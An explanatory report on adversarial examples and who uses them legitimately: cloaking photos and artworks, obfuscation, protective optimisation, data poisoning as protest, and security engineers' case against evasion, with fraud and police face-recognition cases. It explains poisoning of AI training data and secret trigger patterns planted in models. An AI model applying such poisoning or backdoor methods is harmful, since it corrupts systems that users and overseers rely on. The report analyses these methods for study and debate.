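# Legitimate uses of adversarial examples and evasion techniques

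## What adversarial examples are and who uses them without malice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. Most research on adversarial examples comes from computer security, where the person altering the input is an attacker, such as a spammer who rewords an advertisement to get it past a filter. People with no criminal purpose use the same methods to hide photographs from face recognition, keep artworks out of AI training, and probe systems whose owners will not let anyone look inside. In this report, the operator is whoever runs the machine learning system, a subject is a person on whom the operator uses it, with or without their consent, and an evader is anyone who evades a system, whatever the motive.

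### How a classifier and a face recogniser reach a decision

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. The simplest classifiers are linear. They multiply each number by a weight, add up the products to get a score, and compare the score with a cut-off. Training adjusts the weights until the scores give the right categories for a large collection of examples with known answers. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and ends with a score for each category. The category with the highest score becomes the label.

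Face recognition needs something more flexible, because most of the people who pass a camera were never in the training data. Software first detects a face in the photograph and crops the picture to it. A neural network then turns the crop into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training has pushed vectors of the same person close together and vectors of different people apart. To compare two photographs, the system computes the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v:

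cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system declares a match if the result exceeds the operator's threshold. A passport gate makes one comparison, between the traveller and the photograph in the document. A police search compares one face with every vector in a gallery.

Suppose the threshold for a match is 0.5. Two photographs of the same woman with a similarity of 0.7 match, while her photograph and a stranger's, with a similarity of 0.1, do not. If she alters one of her photographs so that the similarity between the two falls to 0.45, the system no longer matches her to herself, which is called dodging. Impersonation means being matched to someone else, and for that she would have to raise the similarity with that person's photographs above 0.5. The operator controls the threshold, however, and can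 lower it to 0.4 so that her own photographs match again. Doing so raises the false-accept rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match.

### Small changes that add up

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who set out to find the closest image to a given one that a network would label differently. Write f for the classifier, x for the original image and l for some wrong label. They looked for the smallest alteration r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in the permitted range of brightness. The alteration is the perturbation. Later work usually turns the problem round and fixes a budget ε, a limit on the size of the perturbation so that people still see the original, and then asks whether any perturbation within that budget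 changes the output:

f(x + r) ≠ f(x), with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

For every network and image they tested, Szegedy and colleagues found a change that was hard to see but made the network mislabel the image. In one varied set of photographs, every altered image was labelled "ostrich". The direction of the change matters much more than its size. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when random noise had made them almost unreadable to people, but it got none right with much fainter adversarial distortions.

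Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to show why small perturbations can have a large effect. The classifier's score is the weighted sum of its inputs, w · x, so a perturbation r adds w · r. If each input can move by at most ε, the perturbation that raises the score most moves every input by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each input then adds ε times the absolute value of its weight. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

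A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and each pixel changes by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 above the cut-off would then score 0.4 below it, though no pixel would have visibly changed. If the same pixels moved up or down at random, their contributions would mostly cancel. With weights of equal magnitude, the typical shift would be about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

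For deep networks, the same paper proposed the fast gradient sign method. The method uses the gradient to find whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction. On handwritten digits, with ε large enough for the changes to be noticeable but not to hinder a human reader, the error rate was 99.9% for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

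Linearity may not be the real cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, tested the linearity assumption directly and found that an image and its adversarial copy did not lie on the same linear stretch of the network's response, and that the response was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Deep networks are clearly vulnerable, but the arithmetic above is exact only for linear models. For deep networks, it is an intuition with evidence against it.

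Hardening a system means making it resistant to evasion, poisoning or extraction. The best-known method against evasion is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the deeper network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Access, surrogates and transfer

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Someone with full knowledge of the target model, including its weights, has white-box access, while someone who can't access its internals has black-box access. Black-box attackers may still be able to submit inputs and read the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to find an adversarial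 example.

Another method needs no queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, a stand-in they can inspect, and relies on transfer, the perturbation's success on a different model. Perturbations that always work on the surrogate may rarely work on the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by making adversarial digits for one model and feeding them to others. A small neural network misread 20.3% of the digits made for a slightly larger one, which misread 6.6% of those made for the small network. Across all the pairs of models they tested, the rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%, with the highest between two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting.

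A cloak is a protective perturbation that people add to their own photograph or artwork before release. They can seldom inspect or even query the system that will eventually process it, and they have to choose their protection before the system's operator responds. The operator can study a published cloaking tool and develop an adaptive countermeasure, a change made in the knowledge that a given protection is in use. One such countermeasure is purification, which removes the perturbation from an input before the model receives it. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that claims of protection most often fail against adaptive countermeasures.

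### Four kinds of attack, and the threat model

Evasion means altering the input to a trained system so that the system fails to detect, recognise or classify it correctly. Spammers did this long before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes how spammers misspelled words that filters associate with spam and added words typical of legitimate email.

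Poisoning happens earlier, when someone alters data that a model will be trained on so that the trained model behaves differently. An illustrator attempts this by posting altered drawings and expecting a company to collect them to train an image generator.

The other two attacks extract information without changing the system's behaviour. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. A woman might use it to find out whether a company trained its face recogniser on her photograph. Model extraction reconstructs a model's behaviour from its outputs. An auditor could submit thousands of invented loan applications to a credit-scoring system, train a copy on the results, and check whether race influences the copy's decisions.

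Security engineers organise such cases with a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, and what that party wants, knows and can do. In Biggio and Roli's version, the attacker's goal may be to slip past the system while leaving it running (an integrity violation), to make it useless to others (an availability violation) or to learn something private. The attacker may want one particular error, as in impersonation, or any error at all, as in dodging. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. Capability covers whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs, and what the alteration must leave intact. For example, disguised malware must still work, and a cloaked portrait must still look like the person it shows.

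A teacher might cloak her holiday pictures so that strangers cannot look her up. In threat-model terms, she wants an integrity violation through any error, has black-box knowledge, and can alter her own images before upload. A swindler hiding from his former victims would have the same threat model. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about masks, noting that a face recognition system cannot distinguish a protester from a bank robber.

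### The people who use these methods, and what they want

People who post photographs of themselves want their friends, but not face search engines, to recognise them. Fawkes, a cloaking tool from 2020, is the best-known attempt to make this possible. This is a fairly modest aim, since it concerns only pictures that the person controls.

Protesters want to be in public without ending up in a database, but they control neither the camera nor the image. Albert and colleagues discuss masks, patterned clothing and printed spectacle frames as successive steps in a contest with a police force that keeps improving its face recogniser. They also mention photographers who want to publish pictures of protests without software identifying everyone in them. One project of this kind, EqualAIs, perturbed images so that software would be less likely to detect a face. If the software detects no face, the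 process stops before it compares any vectors.

Artists need to show their work online to earn a living, but they don't want image generators to learn to imitate them. Glaze, a cloak for artworks, is meant to prevent this.

Auditors want information that the operator withholds. In the lending case, Albert and colleagues suggest that attacking the model may be one of the only ways to discover whether decisions depend on race or gender. Membership inference can similarly help people learn whether they have grounds to sue a face recognition company.

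Security researchers attack systems in order to improve them, a practice known as red teaming. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from protective use. The distinction is justified because the two groups' aims can conflict, even though neither is malicious. A red team that finds a weakness in a face recogniser hopes the operator will fix it, but the fix may disable a cloak that someone else relies on to avoid recognition.

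Platforms and model owners use the techniques too. A website can add perturbations to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to tell people from bots, so that automated solvers fail while people still pass. A company can poison its own model by training it to give a telltale answer to a secret pattern, and later use that answer to prove that a copy was stolen.

Several of these uses are older than the 2013 paper. In 2006 Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends decoy queries to search engines so that the user's real searches are hard to pick out. Spoiling the data from which an operator builds a profile is close to poisoning, although TrackMeNot perturbs no image and needs no gradient. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, a set of asymmetric hairstyles and blocks of make-up designed to break up the patterns by which software of the time detected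 faces. He ignored the requirement that the change be imperceptible, so the make-up is conspicuous to people nearby. Spammers also borrowed from defensive techniques. Around 2006, as Biggio and Roli recount, they began to put their messages into pictures and cover them with noise resembling the patterns that websites used in CAPTCHAs to keep spam bots out.

### Three views of these uses

Some hold that people may evade systems that others use on them, particularly if they had no say in the deployment and have no practical way to opt out. Others treat every successful evasion as a security flaw, whatever the motive. The taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues classifies evasion as an integrity violation based on its effect on the system. Still others consider attacks legitimate in testing and auditing, when they expose a fault to someone who can correct it or hold the operator to account.

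Part of the disagreement is technical. If protection and attack use the same technique, any tool that helps the teacher also helps the swindler, and any defense against the swindler also hinders the teacher. It is also unsettled how well the protections work once operators adapt to them, whether they are applied to photographs, to clothing and faces in front of a camera, or to artworks and training data. The remaining disputes are about what the law permits and how a threat model should treat someone who evades a system for a good reason.

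## The view that people may evade systems used on them

A commuter who walks past a police camera has usually had no say in where it stands, what software processes the pictures or whose faces are in the database it searches. People who defend her right to evade the system mainly cite this lack of say. They accept that a criminal could use the same technique, but think her position relative to the operator matters more than the technique.

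### Legibility and the politics of security

Albert and colleagues begin with an idea from the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott described how states replaced complicated local practices, such as customs about names or land, with standard categories that officials could record and monitor centrally. He called the result legibility. A village may know who can graze sheep on which field in which month, but distant tax officials need numbered plots and registered owners.

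Machine learning makes more things legible to officials. A police officer at a demonstration recognises the people she already knows, whereas a face recognition system can compare everyone in the crowd with a gallery of stored faces. Albert and colleagues think that legibility on this scale is what attracts governments and other institutions that want to control large populations. They cite Meredith Whittaker, then director of the research institute AI Now, who observed that face recognition is usually used by people who already have power, such as employers, landlords and the police.

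Operators deploy these systems so fast and so widely that the people subject to them may be unable to opt out or control them democratically. Albert and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which collected public images from the internet to build an application that could, at least in theory, identify anyone. People who wanted to opt out had to send the company an image of their government identification.

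Security engineers call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived", without mentioning who might deceive it. That person could be a thief, a pro-democracy protester, or an academic checking whom the training data leaves out. A defence against the thief also works against the protester and the academic, so an engineer who makes a face recogniser harder to deceive may unintentionally help to suppress dissent, and may push a government towards more invasive surveillance.

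Albert and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Langdon Winner's well-known example of the low bridges over the parkways between New York City and Long Island. Buses could not pass under them, which kept out poorer New Yorkers who had no car. Later scholars have questioned whether anyone built the bridges low for that purpose. The comparison still holds, because the bridges had this effect whatever their designer intended.

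The argument shows that hardening a system is a political choice as well as a technical one, but not that any particular evader is in the right. That would also require an account of which systems deserve resistance. The premise about consent is also more plausible in some places than in others. As the same paper mentions, several US municipalities have banned their police from using face recognition, so some people have controlled it through ordinary politics. The premise is much more plausible for the subjects of an authoritarian government, or for someone whose pictures are in the database of a company she has never dealt with.

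### Obfuscation as a weapon of the weak

*Obfuscation: A User's Guide for Privacy and Protest* (Brunton and Nissenbaum, 2015) supplies more of the missing moral argument. The book generalises from Nissenbaum's work on the decoy-search extension TrackMeNot. Obfuscation means deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. The simplest case is chaff, the foil-backed strips of paper that aircraft dropped during the Second World War. Each strip was half the wavelength of the enemy's radar and produced an echo like an aeroplane's. The radar operator knew a real plane was somewhere on the screen but couldn't find it, and the crew needed only a few minutes of confusion.

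Obfuscation and adversarial examples overlap but are not the same. TrackMeNot's decoys are ordinary searches and need no model to misclassify them. HyperFace, a textile pattern by Adam Harvey, the artist behind CV Dazzle, is both, because it gives face detection software many false faces to find.

*The Fantasy of Opting Out*, an article adapted from Brunton and Nissenbaum's book, explains why most people don't simply refuse to take part in these systems. It follows an ordinary city-dweller through a day. Cameras film her in the hallway, the lift and the underground. Her phone logs her movements, her travel pass records when she enters the station, and her electricity meter may reveal when she gets up. In a democracy, nearly all of this is voluntary in theory. But someone who refused it all would have trouble getting credit or insurance, pay more for groceries and wait longer at toll booths,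 so most people accept terms they would not have chosen.

The same people also know very little about what happens to their data. A lender or landlord may use it to decide on an application without the applicant knowing what data they hold or how they interpret it. Brunton and Nissenbaum call this information asymmetry. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they recommend obfuscation when people cannot opt out, face someone with more power and information, can't tell what is being done with their data or with what consequences, and have neither trust nor adequate safeguards. These conditions all concern the evader's situation rather than her motives.

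Brunton and Nissenbaum borrow another idea from Scott to describe the tactic itself. Scott studied how Malaysian peasants with little visible power resisted through many small acts of defiance, which he called "weapons of the weak". The book admits that the strong can use them too. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight*, an interviewer reminded Brunton that the Russian and Mexican governments had used automated Twitter accounts to bury opposition hashtags in gibberish. Brunton replied that he didn't expect every kind of group to take up obfuscation, since a government with a secret police has other means. The Twitter accounts are evidence against that prediction, but the moral argument doesn't depend on it, because the argument justifies obfuscation only for the weaker party.

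Brunton and Nissenbaum raise four objections to their own proposal: dishonesty, free riding, waste and the pollution of data. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review of their book in Issues in Science and Technology, they concede that obfuscation is lying but argue that a legitimate end may justify it. The reviewer wondered whether all obfuscation is lying, and they do seem to concede too much. A decoy search misrepresents what the user wants to know, but a cloaked photograph is still an accurate likeness to people, and someone with a strange haircut isn't asserting anything.

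Brunton and Nissenbaum's more general reply, in *Obfuscation*, draws on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that a just society gives everyone the same basic liberties and permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off and are attached to positions open to all. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that people on the wrong side of the asymmetries are in effect among the worst-off members of an information society. They conclude that a just society's policies should leave these people free to obfuscate, within ethical limits, even if this somewhat harms the interests of those on the right side.

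This is a good reply to an advertising company that complains about its profits, but the remaining charges, such as free riding, also concern harm to other people. *AdNauseam baffle web trackers by obfuscating your movements online* (2015) quotes critics who point out that search engines use tracking to improve their results. Someone who runs TrackMeNot enjoys those results while other users provide the data. Those users are no more powerful than she is, so a principle that favours the weak over the strong can't settle the dispute between them. She might answer that they can install the same extension, or that they never really agreed to contribute either. Both answers are reasonable, but if everyone acted on them, the search engine would have less data for improving its results.

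Decoy searches use bandwidth and processing power that other people share, so whether they are wasteful is a matter of proportion. The harm from polluting data depends on who else uses it. A false interest in golf hurts an advertiser slightly, but decoy searches for fever and cough could mislead an epidemiologist following an outbreak. Brunton and Nissenbaum acknowledge that some of these databases have civic uses. They would judge each instance of obfuscation separately and find some unacceptable.

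Some critics share the worry about surveillance but reject evasion as the remedy. Richards and Hartzog, in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, call privacy through obfuscation second-best at most, because rules and good design could make it safe to process personal data in the first place. The writer David Brin is much harsher in an article for the IEET, a technology ethics institute. He says he has spent twenty years asking for one case in which hiding truly thwarted would-be tyrants or helped to keep a society free. Brunton and Nissenbaum offer obfuscation as an addition to law and regulation, and don't claim that it can achieve these things alone. People whose legislature has not passed protective rules may still prefer second-best privacy to none.

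### Protective Optimization Technologies

*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) formulates intervention from outside a system as a mathematical problem. Protective Optimization Technologies, or POTs, are tools that let the people affected by a system change its results without the operator's cooperation. Kulynych and colleagues developed the idea in response to research on algorithmic fairness, which mostly gives operators methods for correcting their own systems.

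They start with what the operator wants. A bank or a navigation company receives inputs x from the world and chooses the settings θ of its system so as to get the greatest value U:

θ* = argmax over θ of U(x; θ)

Suppose that the operator is public-spirited and also tries to maximise the benefit to society. It can only use its own estimate of that benefit, which may differ from the true benefit B. If θ* now stands for the settings it chooses on the basis of the estimate, and θ° for those it would have chosen had it known B, the harm it failed to take into account is

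ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

Economists call such an effect on others an externality, and a negative ΔB means that society is worse off. This may happen because the operator misunderstood its users or left out people who don't use the system. A home-rental site, for example, can treat all its guests equally and still disrupt the neighbourhoods they stay in. Sometimes the system's goal is itself the problem, and better estimates won't help. A face recognition system could work equally well for every skin colour and still deprive a whole population of privacy.

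The operators of real systems may not act in the public interest. In a companion paper, *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) argue that fairness and profit can easily conflict. For example, they say Uber could match drivers and riders without discriminating between drivers and still keep all the drivers' wages low.

People outside the company can't alter θ, but they can alter some of the inputs. If they change x to x′ at a cost C, the operator will adjust its settings to the new inputs, so they have to plan for its response. This gives a problem with two levels:

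minimise over x′ both C(x → x′) and −B_pot(θ′), where θ′ = argmax over θ of U(x′; θ)

B_pot is the benefit as the people who intervene define it. In the inner problem, on the right, the operator pursues its own interest. In the outer problem, the people who intervene look for changes that take few resources and make the result of that pursuit better for those they want to protect.

Kulynych and colleagues tested this on towns troubled by Waze, a navigation app that sends drivers through side streets when the motorway is slow. One was Leonia, New Jersey, near a bridge into New York City. It had tried closing its streets to outsiders, but the closure turned out to be illegal. The researchers represented the town as a network of 251 junctions and 661 stretches of road, and assumed that Waze picks the faster route. They then looked for the smallest total length of road the town could slow down,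 for instance with speed bumps or lower limits, to keep the motorway faster.

Driving through Leonia takes about four minutes, so on their assumptions Waze starts routing cars through it when motorway traffic slows to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could add up to 25% to the time it takes to drive each street, that threshold would fall to 26 miles per hour. With increases of up to 75%, it would fall to 19. For Lieusaint in France, a 75% increase lowered the threshold from 16 miles per hour to below 10.

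These are calculations from map data, since no town actually altered its streets. They also show that residents' own journeys would take longer, particularly in Lieusaint, and the diverted cars would probably go through some other town. Once the motorway comes to a standstill, no change to the town's roads will keep the traffic out. The case is also unusually easy to justify ethically, because a town council that installs speed bumps acts openly and has authority over its own roads. Overdorf and colleagues mention a rougher version, in which residents reported road closures and heavy traffic on their streets so that Waze would route drivers elsewhere. If the reports are false, they deceive the drivers as well as Waze.

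The other case study is closer to adversarial machine learning, because it uses poisoning. Kulynych and colleagues simulated a bank with a data set of 1,000 German loans, 70% of which had been repaid, and trained a simple classifier on 800 of them to predict repayment. It was right on 75.5% of the other 200, not much better than the roughly 70% expected from approving everybody. They wanted to help applicants with little money in their accounts whom the classifier wrongly expected to default. Volunteers would take out loans and repay them, so that the bank would include their records when it next trained the classifier.

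To decide which loans the volunteers should take, the researchers generated many plausible applications. They added each one separately to the training data, retrained the classifier and measured how its errors on the target group changed, then combined the applications that had helped most. Ten extra loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced the number of wrong refusals in the group by nine. When other customers also took out loans before the bank retrained, the reduction was seven.

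The volunteers did not lie, since they actually borrowed and repaid the money. But the bank also began to approve more people who would not repay, and these errors rose sharply from the seventh added loan. The simulation also assumes that the volunteers can use the bank's training data. Kulynych and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that poisoning often transfers between simple models, but they did not test it on a real lender.

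They also doubt whether easier credit would help the group, because expensive loans can leave poor borrowers worse off in the long run. This weakens one of the main arguments for outside intervention, which is that people know their own interests better than an operator does. The volunteers are not the people the bank refused, so they can misjudge what those people need just as the bank can.

The paper's list of existing tools is broader than either case study. AdNauseam, a later project by Howe and Nissenbaum, clicks on every advertisement a user receives so that the user's profile is useless. Uber drivers switch off their apps together to make the company raise its prices. The list also includes faking a fitness tracker's data to obtain insurance benefits, and doctors changing the codes on claims to get higher payments. An insurer would call both fraud. Kulynych and colleagues say they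 are concerned with social justice, and admit that operators may describe the tools as gaming the system. They also admit that they struggled to justify the tools in utilitarian terms, because the operator's losses count in the total. And if everybody intervenes, those with the most knowledge and money will probably do it best.

### Data poisoning as civil disobedience

Some of these interventions may break the law, and the theory of obfuscation already contained a reason for doing so. In a post that the blogger Dissent (2014) republished as *Encryption as protest*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that researchers in his field judge privacy tools by whether they withstand an adversary, but that Nissenbaum and others also see them as a means of protest or civil disobedience.

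*In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* (Tanner, Vered and Cadman, 2026), an essay in The Conversation by three Monash University academics, applies the idea to AI training. They note that philosophers have long accepted civil disobedience where legal practices cause serious injustice. They argue that if AI companies, with the state's approval, damage people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe and secure work, then poisoning their training data may be justified even if it is illegal. They cite Rawls, who regarded civil disobedience as helping to stabilise a constitutional system.

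Rawls thought that civil disobedience needed more than an injustice to justify it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious act against the law, usually intended to change laws or policies. On his account, protesters show their respect for law in general by acting openly and accepting the legal consequences. He also thought that they should normally have tried the ordinary political channels first. Tanner and colleagues discuss injustice and possible harm to third parties, but not openness, last resort or punishment.

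The most obvious problem is openness. Rosa Parks, whom the essay mentions, refused to give up her seat while the driver and other passengers watched. But protective perturbations are often designed to be imperceptible, and a poisoned document works only if the company takes it for a normal one. The essay's other examples, such as hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls, come from the history of sabotage, which was usually done in secret.

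One possible reply is that a practice can be public even if its individual instances are not. Illustrators could announce that some of the pictures on a website are poisoned without revealing which. Brunton and Nissenbaum note that collective protest works better when the adversary knows about the poisoned data, although obfuscation for some other purposes fails once the adversary knows about it. An illustrator who only wants to keep her work out of training could label every poisoned picture. If the company then discards them all, she has what she wanted. Someone who wants to damage the model has to hide which pictures are poisoned, so willingness to label them is a fairly good way to tell refusal from sabotage.

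Rawls suggests another reply by distinguishing civil disobedience from "conscientious evasion", in which people break an unjust law covertly, as those who secretly defied the fugitive slave laws did. A dissident who cloaks her photographs fits the second description much better, since she is not appealing to the public and it would be absurd to require her to inform the police. But under this reply, evasion loses the special standing that civil disobedience has as a way of addressing one's fellow citizens.

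It is also hard to show that these techniques are a last resort. Tanner and colleagues list boycotts, strikes, protests and lawsuits among the current forms of resistance to AI, so other channels remain open. An artist can answer that a company may train on her pictures long before a court rules. This gives her a good reason to protect her own pictures in the meantime, but not to fill the web with false information.

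The essay itself provides the main objection about proportion. People trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. If 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model of any size, as the essay claims, a handful of people could mislead millions of users who had no say. The hotel workers' tactic had a similar problem, since guests got salt in their coffee.

Rawls's account of civil disobedience also requires accepting the legal penalty, which anonymous poisoners do not do. He was writing about nearly just societies, and few people would expect a protester to surrender to a government that tortures its opponents. The requirement is more reasonable in a democracy, where an artist could meet it by publicly acknowledging what she has done. If an act is lawful, as cloaking one's own photographs may well be, it carries no penalty and needs no defence as civil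 disobedience.

### Criteria of legitimacy, and where they conflict

Al-Maliki and colleagues come closest to a formal definition. They describe "adversarial machine learning for social good" as a line of research that uses lessons from adversarial attacks to address problems that harm human life, or to make socially beneficial applications possible, without introducing new kinds of harm to society. They also apply the term to any adversarial attack with a legitimate human rights or humanitarian motive. An attack can meet the second definition but not the first. For example, someone who poisons a medical chatbot to protest its maker's treatment of workers may have a legitimate motive, but can still harm patients who rely on its answers. The first definition also excludes only new kinds of harm, so it allows attacks that increase existing kinds.

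Defining legitimate evasion by motive also conflicts with Brunton and Nissenbaum's criteria, which concern the evader's situation. A swindler whose face is in a police gallery can't opt out, has less power than the police and doesn't know what they do with his data. He meets most of their conditions for obfuscation, and only the proviso about ethical limits excludes him. Judging motives would exclude him directly, but a government that asked people to justify their masks would learn what the protesters among them want to hide.

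The authors disagree most about harm to others. Brunton and Nissenbaum allow some harm to the interests of the powerful. Kulynych and colleagues also allow people to shift a harm to where it does less damage or is easier to deal with. That may be fair when a bank bears the loss, but Leonia's traffic could end up in a poorer town, and passengers who are no richer than the drivers pay Uber's raised prices. Both cases are doubtful under the stricter condition of Al-Maliki and colleagues.

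It also matters who applies the criteria. Tanner and colleagues refer to rights and to state-approved practices, which other people can examine and argue about. Kulynych and colleagues rely more on the people affected, who know first-hand what a system does to them. But someone can know first-hand that a system harms them without knowing that the harm is unjust. A shoplifter whom a store's cameras recognise on every visit, for example, also has first-hand knowledge of the system's effects.

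## The view that evasion is a security flaw whatever the motive

A security engineer who learned of a way past a store's cameras would try to close it, whether a shoplifter or a protester had found it, because anyone who learns of it can use it. People outside the field may mistake this for indifference to politics.

### A model receives the input and not the reason for it

A model's input describes an image or a message but not the sender's purpose, so the face recogniser in the example from Albert and colleagues can't tell a protester from a bank robber. The operator could try to supply that information, for instance by keeping a list of people the system should ignore. But a dissident would then have to identify herself to the police force she is avoiding, and a fugitive could apply with a false story.

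One decision, to close the gap or leave it open, therefore has to cover everybody who uses the same trick, but this doesn't settle which decision is right. Let p be the share of evaders who would do harm, H the harm that each of them would do if the trick kept working, and L the loss to each of the others if it stopped working. Closing the gap does more good than harm if

pH > (1 − p)L

Suppose 1,000 people use the same trick to avoid recognition, and ten of them are violent fugitives. If H, the harm prevented by stopping each fugitive's evasion, is 500 units, and L, the harm to each other evader, is 1, then closing the gap prevents 5,000 units of harm and causes 990. If recognition means prison for the other 990 people, L might also be 500, and closing the gap then causes 495,000 units of harm. These invented numbers show why engineers and activists can agree on the model but disagree about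 whether to close the gap. Engineers tend to think of banks, whose honest customers have almost no reason to defeat an identity check, while activists tend to think of a police state, where being recognized can lead to prison.

### Systems that protect the people they process

Many systems are more like the bank's. Email users want their spam filters to work, and laptop owners want their malware scanners to work. An automatic passport gate protects the owner of a stolen passport. A patient needs the software that reads her scan to be right, even if someone has altered the scan to support a false insurance claim. Passengers and pedestrians need a car to recognise a stop sign that a prankster has covered with stickers. Someone who alters an abuse image to get it past a detector acts against the interests of the child in it.

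None of these people asked for the attack, so the argument from consent counts against the evader here. EU law is also set to require makers of high-risk systems to protect those systems against such manipulation.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends research on models that provably withstand small perturbations. It argues that a lack of robustness creates security problems, that making models larger does not ensure robustness, and that robustness can make the whole system safer. It also takes seriously the objection that adversarial examples matter little in practice because a model is usually one of several components. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) takes this objection further, arguing that contrived cases can always fool human judgement too, and that safety depends on whether someone is likely enough to attempt the attack where the model is in use.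 An operator can also keep attackers away from the model instead of making it harder to fool.

### Fraud against face checks

Attackers are trying to fool face recognition where it protects money or identity. Spanish police arrested a man who allegedly tried 38 times to impersonate 30 people to obtain digital certificates, which carry legal weight as signatures. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), he used deepfakes and forged documents in live video checks and had more than 320 phone lines, many registered under stolen identities.

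The largest figure comes from China, though the source is weaker. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026) reports that a group in Jiaozhou bought people's names, identity numbers and photographs for less than two dollars a profile. The group allegedly turned the photographs into moving faces, used them to pass the liveness checks on social media and video apps, and sold more than 80,000 accounts.

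Police in Ahmedabad, India, arrested three more members of a gang that had targeted Aadhaar, the national identity system. Its victims had done nothing riskier than post a photograph. NDTV's *Interstate Gang Used Deepfakes To Commit Aadhaar Loan Fraud, Busted* reports that the gang made videos of them blinking and used the videos to replace the phone numbers linked to their identities, which let it open bank accounts and borrow in their names. Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) reports that the loans were usually 25,000 to 50,000 rupees and that the gang took in 1 to 1.5 million rupees a year.

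These are mostly police allegations, and they support the engineer's case only in part. All three involve impersonation, whereas a protester or a teacher who cloaks her pictures wants to avoid being recognized. The fraudsters also used synthetic video, not small perturbations. Checking that video comes from a live camera would hinder some of them without affecting a cloaked holiday photograph.

These cases came to light without a more robust model. The Spanish suspect's face-changing software failed for a moment and showed his real face, and the Indian case was discovered when a businessman stopped receiving his security codes. This fits the argument of *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023). The paper reviewed publicly documented attacks and identified changes to the design of the surrounding system that could have reduced the risk, though it found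 that some cases did require a robust model. Where changes outside the model are enough, the operator can stop fraudsters without interfering with protesters.

### What the police claim for live face recognition

The two are harder to separate when both walk past the same camera. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. London's watchlist has images of about 17,000 people, mostly custody photographs, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). If the software finds a likely match, an officer compares the pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

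The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* counts 962 arrests from the deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, over a quarter of them involving violence against women and girls. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* puts the total since the start of 2024 at more than 2,100 arrests. A scarf that reliably hid protesters from these cameras would also have hidden some of the people arrested.

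Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, answered that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest, and that the cameras treat millions of innocent people as suspects. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because the watchlist also includes people under court orders. Cameras in Lewisham flagged a registered sex offender whose order forbade him to use software that hid his browsing history. Officers found such software, and he went to prison for 20 months. The second point stands, because the police scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest.

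Big Brother Watch also objected that 80% of those wrongly flagged were black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that this was eight people out of ten. Ten people are too few to measure bias precisely, and interpreting the percentage requires knowing who walked past the cameras. The Met cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the system balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses, though critics dispute the analysis.

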